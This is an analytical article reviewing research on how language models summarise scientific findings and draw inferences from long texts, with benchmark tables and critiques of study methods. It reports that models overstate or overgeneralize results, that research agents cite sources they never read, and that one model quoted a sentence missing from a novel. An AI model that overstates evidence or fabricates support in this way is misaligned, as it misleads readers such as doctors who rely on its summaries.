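| From description to recommendation | Older adults with mild insomnia should take evening walks. |

The generic version could be about all such adults or only some, and it leaves out the 40 percent of walkers who still lay awake. The present-tense version includes the numbers but applies them to everyone of that age with mild insomnia, not only the people in the trial. The recommendation implies that someone has weighed the benefit against the knee pain and against other treatments, which the researchers may have deliberately avoided doing.

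Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries of these abstracts had one, for each of three prompts. One prompt just asked for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
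| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to overgeneralize more. That holds for Llama and Claude, whose later versions produced more generalized conclusions with the plain prompt. But DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5, which are also newer, did better with that prompt than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. The researchers also recommend Claude for summarizing science because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries still had twice as many generalized conclusions as the abstracts, and only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5's.

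The older models' problem was almost entirely with medical abstracts. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 had a generalized conclusion, so 88 of the 100 from the broader journals must have had one. By the same subtraction, each of the four older models, given the plain prompt, generalized in 83 to 91 of its summaries of those 100, about as often as the abstracts did. Medical journals report results in the past tense much more consistently, so a summary has more room to generalize. The newer models summarized only medical texts, so it is not known whether they would overgeneralize elsewhere.

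Tense also affects the results more than the three categories suggest. Peters and Chin-Yee count a summary as a new overgeneralization if it has a generalized conclusion and its abstract has none. For every older model and prompt, the number of these summaries equals the number that shifted from past to present tense. This is expected because a generic claim is in the present tense by definition and a recommendation nearly always is. In effect, the main measure seems to be whether a summary states any result in the present tense, even a hedged one such as "evening walks may help."

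### Asking for accuracy

The accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95 percent interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with its count falling from 31 to 24.

Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare this to people who can't help thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to. But DeepSeek's count also rose to 68 with the step-by-step prompt, which doesn't mention inaccuracy. Summary length may be a simpler explanation. A summary counts as generalized if it contains even one generalized claim, so if the longer prompts led to longer summaries, each summary had more chances to contain one.

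Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At temperature 0, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 percent lower than at 0.7. Ordinary chatbot users usually can't change this setting.

### How people compare

Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of the 100 medical articles with human-written ones from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts summarize research for doctors. The human summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek generalized far more often than the human ones (odds ratio 4.85). The comparison didn't include Claude, the model family that generalized least on the abstracts.

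An odds ratio of 4.85 compares odds, and the odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). If 30 percent of human summaries had a generalized conclusion, about 68 percent of the models' summaries would have one, which is a little over twice the human rate, not five times.

People who describe this result have also overstated it. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings. Llama wasn't in the human comparison, which covered only 600 of the models' summaries. Even Peters and Chin-Yee's abstract refers to "science summaries", although every article in that comparison was medical. The human baseline was also demanding, because experts wrote those summaries carefully for doctors. Journalists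 or university press officers might do much worse.

The results of other comparisons between people and models depend on what the graders look for. In *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research*, two raters gave full marks for factual accuracy to 82 and 79 percent of ChatGPT-4's summaries, but to 71 and 62 percent of the original human ones. However, a rater could give full marks for factual accuracy to a summary whose scope is too broad, which Peters and Chin-Yee would call generalized.

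In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to rank human summaries against those of five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five kinds of material. The human summaries won 66 to 90 percent of the comparisons. They were rated higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude were rated higher for coherence. Summaries that read smoothly may therefore seem better than they are.

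### How broad a summary should be

A summary is arguably meant to generalize to some extent. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that Peters and Chin-Yee measure changes in wording without separating exaggeration from reasonable inference. Grawitch argues that readers want to know what a result means, and that just repeating the abstract's cautious phrasing wouldn't tell them.

Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this. They say generalizations are often justified, and that they did not judge whether these ones were. Two of their examples show how much this can vary. In one trial, patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots than patients who took enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective" at preventing clots after these operations, which is presumably what a surgeon would want to know. Another trial found that two weekly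 doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. This summary omits the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and adds a safety claim that the quoted conclusion doesn't make. Both summaries count as overgeneralizations under the study's coding, but only the second would worry most doctors.

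Grawitch also says that abstracts are unusually cautious and that authors generalize much more freely in their discussion sections. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, found something closer to the opposite. An OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, rated how strongly about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the discussion section stated it least strongly, but the social science and humanities journals showed no such pattern. These ratings come from one model and measure how strongly a result is stated, not how broadly it is generalized, but they suggest that a summary can match its abstract and still overstate the study.

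How much a summary can safely leave out also depends on the reader. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, express the value of a summary of length *L* as

*V*(*L*) = *R*(*L*) · *U*(*L*) / *C*(*L*),

where *R* is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, *C* is the attention it costs to read, and *U* is whether the reader can act on it. Shortening a summary raises its value at first, because *C* falls. Below some length, the summary loses the conditions under which the finding holds, and *U* collapses. Nobody has measured these curves, but the idea makes sense. "Evening walks help with insomnia" is enough for a researcher deciding whether to open the paper, and too little for a doctor writing a guideline. The risk is that the doctor finds a summary made for the researcher. Spitale and Germani acknowledge that many people would otherwise read nothing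 at all, in which case even an overstated summary may be better than none.

### Models from 2026

No full replication on 2026 models seems to exist. Grawitch used Peters and Chin-Yee's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise the pair's own paper, and the shifts did not reliably appear. Grawitch tested only that paper and calls the test anecdotal. But in *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated generic scientific claims more highly than both laypeople and scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science where people disfavoured them. The researchers suggest that this overrating may explain why models use so many generics in summaries.

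The closest thing to a replication is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which tested seven AI systems on reports that draw on many sources. The researchers extracted the main conclusions from the reports. One program searched the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A model then rated the mismatch from 1 (none) to 5. On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions rated 3 or more was 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 52 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. Claude had done better than OpenAI's models in the earlier study but did worse here, though the task was different. The ratings are also rough, since a human annotator agreed with only 62 percent of the ratings of 3 or more.

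Some of these systems read few of the sources they cited. Sonnet 5 opened only 2 percent of its cited pages and otherwise relied on search results. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave it the full documents and instructions to calibrate its claims, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 61 to 25 percent. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced overstatement nearly as much. Asking a model to be careful can therefore work, provided it has the text that states the limits of the findings.

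But a model can also overstate a paper that it understands. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, gave six systems, including GPT-6 Astra, 40 questions taken from newly accepted papers and asked whether anyone had already studied each one. In 43 cases, the systems described a cited paper as answering or nearly answering the question, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When the same systems checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. This suggests that much of the overstatement arises when the systems write the answer, not when they read the paper.

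Newer models can also understate claims. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38 percent of the original claims and retracted another 8 percent. Most of the retractions that human checkers examined were justified, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. Asking for scientific accuracy had nearly the same effect, while asking only for polish had none. In *CalBrief* (2026), a test of whether models correctly judge the strength of scientific evidence, an explicit policy on calibration also made them too cautious.

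### The overall trend in a collection of texts

Sometimes the main point is a trend that no single text states. Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Facts*, call the ability to find such trends "distributional reading comprehension." Their test uses YouTube comments on ten films and ten songs released between July and October 2025, after the models' training data ended. A model reads 50 comments about one film or song, along with basic facts such as the cast and plot, and answers questions about what viewers discuss and whether they like it.

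GPT-5.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast each labelled every comment as positive or negative and assigned it one of four topics, such as acting or storyline. Grok 4 Fast also took the test. The answer key uses the majority label, which matched the human annotators' label in 95 percent of cases. The 540 questions cover sentiment or topic overall, one given the other (such as sentiment among comments on the acting), and combinations of both. In each case, the model has to estimate the percentages and name the most frequent and second most frequent categories.

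Guo and colleagues score the estimates by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the estimated and true shares. If 60 percent of comments are positive and the model estimates 70, it is 10 points too high on positive and 10 too low on negative. The distance is 0.10 and the score is 0.90. Splitting the comments evenly, 50/50, would also score 0.90 here, so the guessing baseline for estimates is high. These are the scores as percentages:

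| Model | Estimates | Most frequent | Second most frequent | Second most frequent combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 88.1 | 83.9 | 73.2 | 55.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 86.8 | 80.5 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.9 | 80.4 | 76.0 | 66.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.1 | 75.1 | 67.8 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.2 | 75.5 | 60.4 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.9 | 67.3 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Guessing | 57.7 | 31.4 | 31.5 | 12.5 |

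The last column is the hardest, with eight possible combinations to rank. Its scores are all multiples of one eighteenth, so they seem to be based on only 18 questions, and one more right answer would add almost 6 points. The questions also have no human baseline, and a person who read 50 comments once without keeping a tally might do poorly.

Counting probably causes some of the difficulty. The models had no tools, so they had to classify and tally the comments themselves. They did better when one category was well ahead of the next. GPT-5.1 also improved with more reasoning, up to a medium amount, especially on combinations. Even with the comments hidden, the models did better than guessing, because facts about a film give some idea of how people will react to it. But they generally did better with the comments, so they were using what they read.

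A generic summary such as "viewers loved the acting" leaves out the proportions this test requires. On questions about sentiment or topic alone, GPT-5.1's estimates put an average of only 7 percent of the comments in the wrong category. So a model that leaves a proportion out of its summary may still be able to estimate it when asked.

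## Inference when the question and the text share no words

In the test on YouTube comments, every comment counted toward the answer. Usually only a small part of a long document bears on a question, and the reader has to find that part first. This is much easier when the question and the text share words. A reader asked what happened to the second oven in the bakery passage can look for the word "oven", but a reader asked whether the business shrank has no such word to look for and must recognize that selling an oven is relevant. That is easy in a six-sentence passage, but models have to do it in texts as long as a novel.

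### A landmark that stands for a city

A common test for long inputs is the needle in a haystack. Researchers hide one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and ask a question that only the needle answers. The question usually repeats some of the needle's words, so a model can find the needle by matching them. *NoLiMa* (2025) keeps this set-up but removes nearly all the word overlap.

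One of its needles is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The answer is Yuki, because the opera house is in Dresden. The needle doesn't mention Dresden and the question doesn't mention an opera house, so the reader has to make a gap-filling inference, using outside knowledge of where the opera house is. In a harder version, the question is which character has been to the state of Saxony, so the reader also has to know that Dresden is in Saxony.

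The haystacks consist of snippets from books. These are the percentages of right answers for some of the models, first on short texts of up to about 1,000 tokens and then on longer ones:

| Model | Short text | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 63.9 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 72.1 | 42.7 |
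| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 61.7 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.9 | 32.6 | 13.7 |

All of these models accept at least 128,000 tokens, so even the longest texts in the table fill at most a quarter of the context window. In the main comparison, only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than half of their short-text score at 32,000 tokens. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, kept a larger share of its score than either.

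A model that picks Yuki in a short text can identify where the opera house is and draw the conclusion, so the lack of either ability does not explain the decline. When it fails on the same question in a longer text, it has probably failed to identify the sentence as relevant.

### Why matching words are easier to find

Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, works well for matching words. If the question is who lives next to the Semper Opera House, the tokens for "Semper" in the question and in the sentence containing the answer start out with the same numbers. The model can easily give the earlier token a large weight and pick up the name beside it.

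If the question is about Dresden, the model itself has to connect the city to the opera house. It could add "in Dresden" to its representation of the opera house while processing the needle. But the question comes after the text, so at that point nothing indicates that the city matters more than the building's architecture or its concerts. The model could instead bring up landmarks in Dresden while processing the question, but there are many of them. Either way, the connection is likely to be weaker than an exact match.

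A weak connection suffers more as the text gets longer, because the weights have to add up to one. Suppose that a token in the needle gets a relevance score of *s*, and that *n* other tokens all get a score of 0. The weight on the needle's token is then

*e*^*s* / (*e*^*s* + *n*).

With made-up scores of 12 for a matching word and 8 for an implied link, the weights would be:

| | 1,000 other tokens | 32,000 other tokens |
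|---|---|---|
| Matching word (*s* = 12) | 99% | 84% |
| Implied link (*s* = 8) | 75% | 9% |

This is only a sketch, since a real model has many layers, each with several sets of weights. In an article by the technology news site The Decoder, Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind likewise says that more attention for one token means less for the others.

*NoLiMa* tested this explanation by restoring the word overlap between question and text. When the question asked directly for the fact stated in the needle, Llama 3.3 answered almost perfectly even at 32,000 tokens. In another, multiple-choice version, the character's name appeared in both the question and the needle. The model still had to know where the opera house is, but it did far better than without the shared name. So even a matching word that contributes nothing to the inference can help the model find the right sentence.

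Matching words can also mislead a model. When the researchers added to the text a sentence that contained the question's keyword but had nothing to do with the answer, GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. They define effective length as the longest text on which a model keeps at least 85 percent of its short-text score.

Models also did worse when the needle said that the Semper Opera House is next to where Yuki lives than when it said that Yuki lives next to the opera house. Each token in these models can only take in information from earlier tokens. In the original order, "Yuki" comes first, so the tokens for the opera house can include the name, and a model that connects Dresden to the opera house has the answer. In the reversed order, the model needs another step to reach the name.

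Writing out intermediate steps helps, but accuracy still falls as texts get longer. On *NoLiMa*'s ten hardest combinations of question and needle, the reasoning model o1 scored 99.9 percent on short texts, 60.1 percent at 16,000 tokens and 31.1 percent at 32,000. A reasoning model can list places in Dresden to create the missing overlap, then look for them in the text. This works only if the list includes the right place, or if the model happens to find the needle first.

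Small models still have the problem. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7 percent on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 percent at 32,000. On more ordinary questions about documents, its score fell only from 86.4 to 77.0 percent. Changing how the model uses the positions of tokens raised its NoLiMa scores to 56.5 and 29.1 percent. This change doesn't teach the model any new facts, so much of the original failure must have come from how it searched the text.

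A model can still fail after it finds the right sentence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy falls as the input grows even when the model retrieves the relevant information perfectly.

### Dates, sums and places left implicit in documents

For large collections of text, developers often use a search system to pick out the documents most similar to the question, and the model reads only those. If the search system relies on word overlap, it may leave out the one document needed to answer the question.

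Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *ImpliRet*, tested this with 9,000 short chats and forum posts written by a language model. Each document implies a fact that its question states outright:

| Type | In the document | In the question |
|---|---|---|
| Date | A message from 13 October 2024 mentions a visit "seven days ago" | Who or what was it on 6 October? |
| Sum | A Prada bag costs $2,000 and a Gucci bag is 20 percent cheaper | Which bag costs $1,600? |
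| World knowledge | Lenna was at Big Ben | Who was in the UK? |

None of these inferences is hard for someone looking at the right document, but a search system has to rank 1,500 documents for each question, and only one is right. Taghavi and colleagues scored the rankings with nDCG@10. When there is only one right document, this score is 1/log₂(*r* + 1) if the document's rank *r* is 10 or less, and zero otherwise. First place therefore scores 100 percent, third place 50 percent and tenth place 29 percent.

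The best of six search systems averaged 14.9 percent. A system earns at least 29 percent on any question for which it ranks the right document in the top ten, so the best one must have failed to do so for at least 48 percent of the questions.

The result may be even worse than it looks, because a system could score this well without using the implied facts. The documents come in groups of 30 that share a main speaker or a discussion thread. If a system used names and topics to find the right group, then ranked its 30 documents at random, it would average 15.1 percent (the ten possible nonzero scores add up to 4.54, and 4.54/30 = 0.151). The best system did no better than that, so it may have only found the right group by word overlap.

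*Toward Multi-Session Personalized Conversation* (2025) found a similar drop in scores for searches through conversations. Standard methods scored 34 and 38 percent F1 on two ordinary dialogue sets, but 13 and 6 percent on two kinds of question whose evidence was implicit.

Giving the model more documents would get around the search system, but it creates another problem. Taghavi and colleagues gave three models the right document alone, then with 9 or 29 similar ones. The scores are the percentage of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer:

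| Model | Documents | World knowledge | Sums | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 73.8 | 90.1 | 81.9 |
| | 30 | 17.4 | 4.4 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 93.2 | 92.1 | 84.9 |
| | 30 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 92.3 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
| | 30 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 14.9 |

Thirty documents total only about 4,000 to 17,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1 scored at least 85 percent on NoLiMa at similar lengths. The scores probably differ because NoLiMa's haystack contains little that resembles the needle, while here the 29 other documents mention prices, places or dates of the same kind. To find the bag that costs $1,600, the model may have to work out the price in every document.

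A reasoning model can do this one document at a time, which would explain o4-mini's lead. Its score on sums was about the same with 10 documents (76.6) as with 30, but its score on dates fell from 73.9 with 10 documents to 14.9 with 30, even though subtracting seven days is no harder than taking off 20 percent. Taghavi and colleagues don't explain the drop, and there is no human baseline for thirty sets of dates.

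### True and false claims about whole novels

In needle-in-a-haystack tests, the inserted sentence doesn't belong to the surrounding text, which may make it stand out. In a novel, the relevant sentences are part of the story, and a conclusion may depend on several chapters. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) asked people who had read recent novels to write pairs of claims about the books, one true and one false. Their test, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, which average about 98,500 words. Of these books, 63 came out in 2023 or 2024, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

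One pair of claims on NoCha's project page is about Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that a character called Nusis can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false one is that she can. The key turns out to be a cure for a poison and doesn't open any portal, so a reader who takes the word "key" literally will misunderstand the scene.

The model reads the whole book with one claim at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly, so random guessing scores 25 percent. A model that answers "true" to everything would judge half the claims correctly but score zero on pairs. Some small models scored below chance because of a bias toward "true". Gemma-10M, with a simplified prompt, accepted 78 percent of the true claims but rejected only 19 percent of the false ones, and got 7.5 percent of the pairs.

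The first results, from mid-2024, are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o led with 55.8 percent, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 48.1 percent. No open model beat chance. GPT-4 Turbo scored 40.2 percent, although it scored perfectly on a simple needle-in-a-haystack test with 128,000 tokens.

Karpinska and colleagues compare these scores with 97.4 percent for human readers, but the human figure is for single claims, not pairs. New readers of six of the books agreed with the answer key on 148 of 152 claims. If their errors were independent, they would get about 95 percent of pairs right. GPT-4o judged about 77 percent of single claims correctly, so it trails people by about 20 percentage points on single claims and about 39 on pairs.

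GPT-4o was right on 77.5 percent of true claims and 75.9 percent of false ones. If its two answers about each event were independent, it would get both right for 0.775 × 0.759, or 58.8 percent, of pairs. A reader who understands the event should do better, because knowing that one claim is true means knowing that the other is false. GPT-4o did slightly worse, at 55.8 percent, and all six commercial models scored below the rate expected from independent answers. They seem to have judged each claim largely by how plausible it sounded, and two nearly identical claims tend to sound equally plausible.

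### One sentence or the whole book

For 121 of the pairs, readers noted how much of the book someone would need in order to judge them. The table shows how the six commercial models did on average:

| Evidence needed | Pairs | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 15 | 59.8% |
| A longer passage | 48 | 47.6% |
| The whole book | 58 | 41.6% |

The order is what one would expect, but the top row covers only 15 pairs. Models failed on 40 percent of the pairs that one or two sentences could settle, which may be the more striking result. Here too, the claim often rewords what the book says, so it may share few words with the sentences the model needs to find.

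An experiment with four collections of short stories is better evidence for the effect of length, because models judged the same claims with either the relevant story alone (about 21,000 tokens on average) or the entire collection (about 129,000). Claude 3 Opus scored as much as 44.5 points lower with the whole collection. The scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell less, and those of the Gemini models hardly changed. None did very well on single stories either, so length explains only part of their failures.

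Models made some mistakes by rejecting inferences that the text implies but doesn't state. In Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, the ghost of Clover plays music to cheer up her granddaughter and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a claim that called Clover benevolent because the text doesn't explicitly call her that. The prompt may have encouraged this error, since it included an instruction to answer "false" if any part of a claim was false. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 84 percent of the false claims but accepted only 55 percent of the true ones. GPT-4 made the same kind of error when it answered "not specified" on the Discourse Comprehension Test.

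Models could also misread a book and still answer correctly. Karpinska and two co-workers checked models' explanations for correct judgments about books that the three of them had read. Claude 3 Opus had the lowest share of faulty explanations, at 17 percent, compared with 22 percent for GPT-4o and 66 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one case GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who had helped to hide a body, but its explanation quoted a sentence that isn't in the book, about a man grabbing the narrator's neck.

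A search system did not fix these errors. When GPT-4o read only the 50 excerpts that best matched a claim's words, about 17 percent of an average book, it got 73 percent of the pairs right when the evidence was in one or two sentences, but only 41 percent when the pair depended on the whole book. Evidence scattered across a novel is hard to find by word overlap, and the model also received the excerpts out of order.

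### Scores since 2024

Models have improved most at following a long story. Fiction.liveBench has 36 questions about 30 stories from a website for amateur fiction. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, answering them requires drawing inferences from implicit information, understanding what characters know, and following the order of events. Each story also has several shortened versions that keep the key details, so researchers can measure how length affects answers to the same questions.

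The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near perfect performance on long context benchmark* reports that in 2025, o3 became the first model to score 100 percent on the 128,000-token version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6 percent. The difference could be luck, because there are only 36 questions and a model with a true success rate of 92 percent would answer them all correctly about one time in twenty. At 192,000 tokens, close to the limit of its context window, o3's score fell sharply, while a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90 percent.

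*SagaScale* (2026), which asks questions about full-length novels, found the same strength in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model answered 79.6 percent of the questions correctly with the whole book in its context window. Its accuracy did not fall as the books got longer, although the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Gemini 2.5 Pro still missed about a fifth of the questions, but its steady accuracy suggests that length need not be the cause.

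Models did worse on other tests. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tested seven models on a novel's plot, the state of its fictional world and how much time has passed in the story. None stayed reliable beyond 64,000 tokens. These tasks require the model to keep track of events throughout the book, whereas a question on Fiction.liveBench may depend on a few scenes. *LongBench Pro* (2026) tested 46 models and found that the length of text they can use well is typically shorter than their makers advertise.

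Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues returned to NoLiMa's needles in October 2026. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, hid them in texts of 10,000 to a million characters, and asked models to cite the lines that supported their answers. In one item, Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is who can't eat brandade, a dish made with fish. In one version of the test, the researchers also hid a second sentence that states the missing fact, which for this item would be that brandade contains fish. The table shows how often some of the models cited each sentence:

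| Model | Original needle | Added fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 11.8% | 6.5% |

The original needle is the fairer test because a model that already knows what brandade contains doesn't need the added sentence, so leaving it out of the citation is hardly a failure of comprehension. By that measure, the best models have nearly solved the problem at lengths far beyond those at which most models failed in early 2025. But the test uses only a few needles, and the added fact probably makes the original needle easier to find because it supplies part of the link. Newer models also aren't always better, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the needle less often than GPT-4o, which is more than a year older.

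The same study includes a test with long texts in which the evidence is easy to find. Models had to combine two facts hidden among thousands of unrelated ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98 percent of these questions correctly at every length up to a million characters. On the NoLiMa texts, by contrast, asking for citations raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points at lengths between 300,000 and 900,000 characters. These models could evidently make more of the inferences than they did without the request, which probably got them to search more carefully.

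Search systems that compare texts by similarity still lag on these questions. The system that Banerjee and colleagues tested had to fetch about a fifth of the text to be sure of including the needle for a two-step question such as the one about brandade (about 1,900 characters from a text of 10,000, and more than 202,000 from a text of a million). A model that can read the entire text may not gain much from a search that narrows it down for such questions.

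Recent models still struggle with long discussions among many people. On *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests understanding of online discussion threads, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0 percent, or 66.7 percent when it reasoned step by step. GPT-5 averaged 58.3 percent without step-by-step reasoning and 60.8 percent with it. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.7 percent, lower than the older Sonnet 4.5 at 54.4 percent.

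## Clues that no question points to

NoLiMa's question about Dresden shared no words with the text, but it still indicated what to look for. Questions often give readers less help. A doctor who asks whether a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure also needs to hear about the allergy on page three of the file, although the question doesn't mention allergies. To bring up the allergy, a reader has to notice that it matters before inferring anything from it.

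### One question and two clues

*MixRea* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice such clues in short stories. It compares missing them to inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one task can miss something obvious. In the best-known demonstration, from 1999, many people counting passes in a ball game didn't see someone in a gorilla suit walk through it.

Here is a made-up story in the style of the test:

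> Nadia packed her phone charger for a weekend at her uncle's cabin. Her winter boots were still drying by the front door when the taxi came, and she ran out in her canvas shoes. It snowed all the way there.

The question is what will most likely happen if the cabin has no electricity. It directs attention to the phone, but each answer option describes two events, and the second depends on the shoes. The last column shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model that Google released in 2025, chose each type of option:

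| Type of option | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Both events right | Her phone runs out, and her feet get wet in the snow. | 67.9% |
| Clue contradicted | Her phone runs out, and her boots keep her feet dry. | 14.1% |
| Question answered wrongly | She charges her phone every night, and her feet get wet in the snow. | 8.6% |
| Clue ignored | Her phone runs out, and her uncle talks about a film. | 9.4% |

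Gemini had the highest accuracy of the 21 models in the study. Cai and colleagues report that it was right about the question 91.4 percent of the time and about the clue 76.5 percent of the time. The shares for the two middle rows follow from those figures.

Cai and colleagues treat the last row as the direct measure of inattentional blindness, but a model that overlooked the shoes could easily give an answer that belongs in the second row. It would have no reason to doubt that Nadia had her boots, and dry feet are more relevant to a snowy weekend than a film is. The researchers also read the models' explanations of their wrong answers and found that the models mostly focused on the question and neglected the differences between the options. This is better evidence of overlooking, though a model's explanation doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

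The format also makes the question look easier than the clue. Three of the four options answer the question correctly, while only two get the clue right, so blind guessing would score 75 percent on one and 50 percent on the other:

| Model | Right about the question | Right about the clue | Clue ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4 | 76.5 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.4 | 70.9 | 9.5 |
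| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1 | 70.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 66.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3 | 54.9 | 20.3 |
| Guessing | 75 | 50 | 25 |

Guessing doesn't explain the whole gap. If we assume that a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, Gemini's scores correspond to knowing about 66 percent of the answers to the question and 53 percent of the answers about the clue. For GPT-4o, the figures are 66 and 33 percent.

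The answer options may also allow a shortcut. The right option shares its first event with two of the wrong options and its second event with the third, so a test-taker could pick the option whose parts recur most often without reading the story. The researchers made the options overlap on purpose, to make the wrong ones tempting. No model can have exploited the pattern consistently, because none got more than 67.9 percent right, but testing the models with the story hidden would show whether the pattern helped them.

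### Where the clues came from

The stories come from an earlier dataset, *Possible Stories* (Ashida and Sugawara, 2022), which has several endings for each of 1,313 very short stories. Crowd workers wrote questions that each make one ending the most likely. In one story, Cindy plants vegetables and puts up a short fence to keep out groundhogs. If other hungry animals are nearby, the most likely ending is that something still eats the vegetables. When asked for the best outcome for the crops, a reader should choose the ending with a good harvest.

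To build MixRea, Cai and colleagues took two questions about the same story. They kept one as the question and had GPT-4o work the other into the story as a clue. The right option combines the answers to both. Those two questions about Cindy's story couldn't be combined this way, because the vegetables can't be both eaten and harvested in plenty. The researchers had several models vote on whether items had such conflicts. They then reviewed 958 of the 2,246 items by hand, so some faulty items may well remain.

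MixRea has no human baseline. On the original questions in *Possible Stories*, the majority answer among three people was right 92.5 percent of the time. But those questions ask for only one event and point directly to what matters, so people would probably score lower on MixRea.

### Errors that cluster by story

MixRea uses each story in an average of 3.34 items, each with a different combination of question and clue. Consistency is the share of stories for which a model gets every item right. Gemini had the highest consistency, at 42.8 percent. Cai and colleagues see the large gap between accuracy and consistency as a sign of unstable reasoning.

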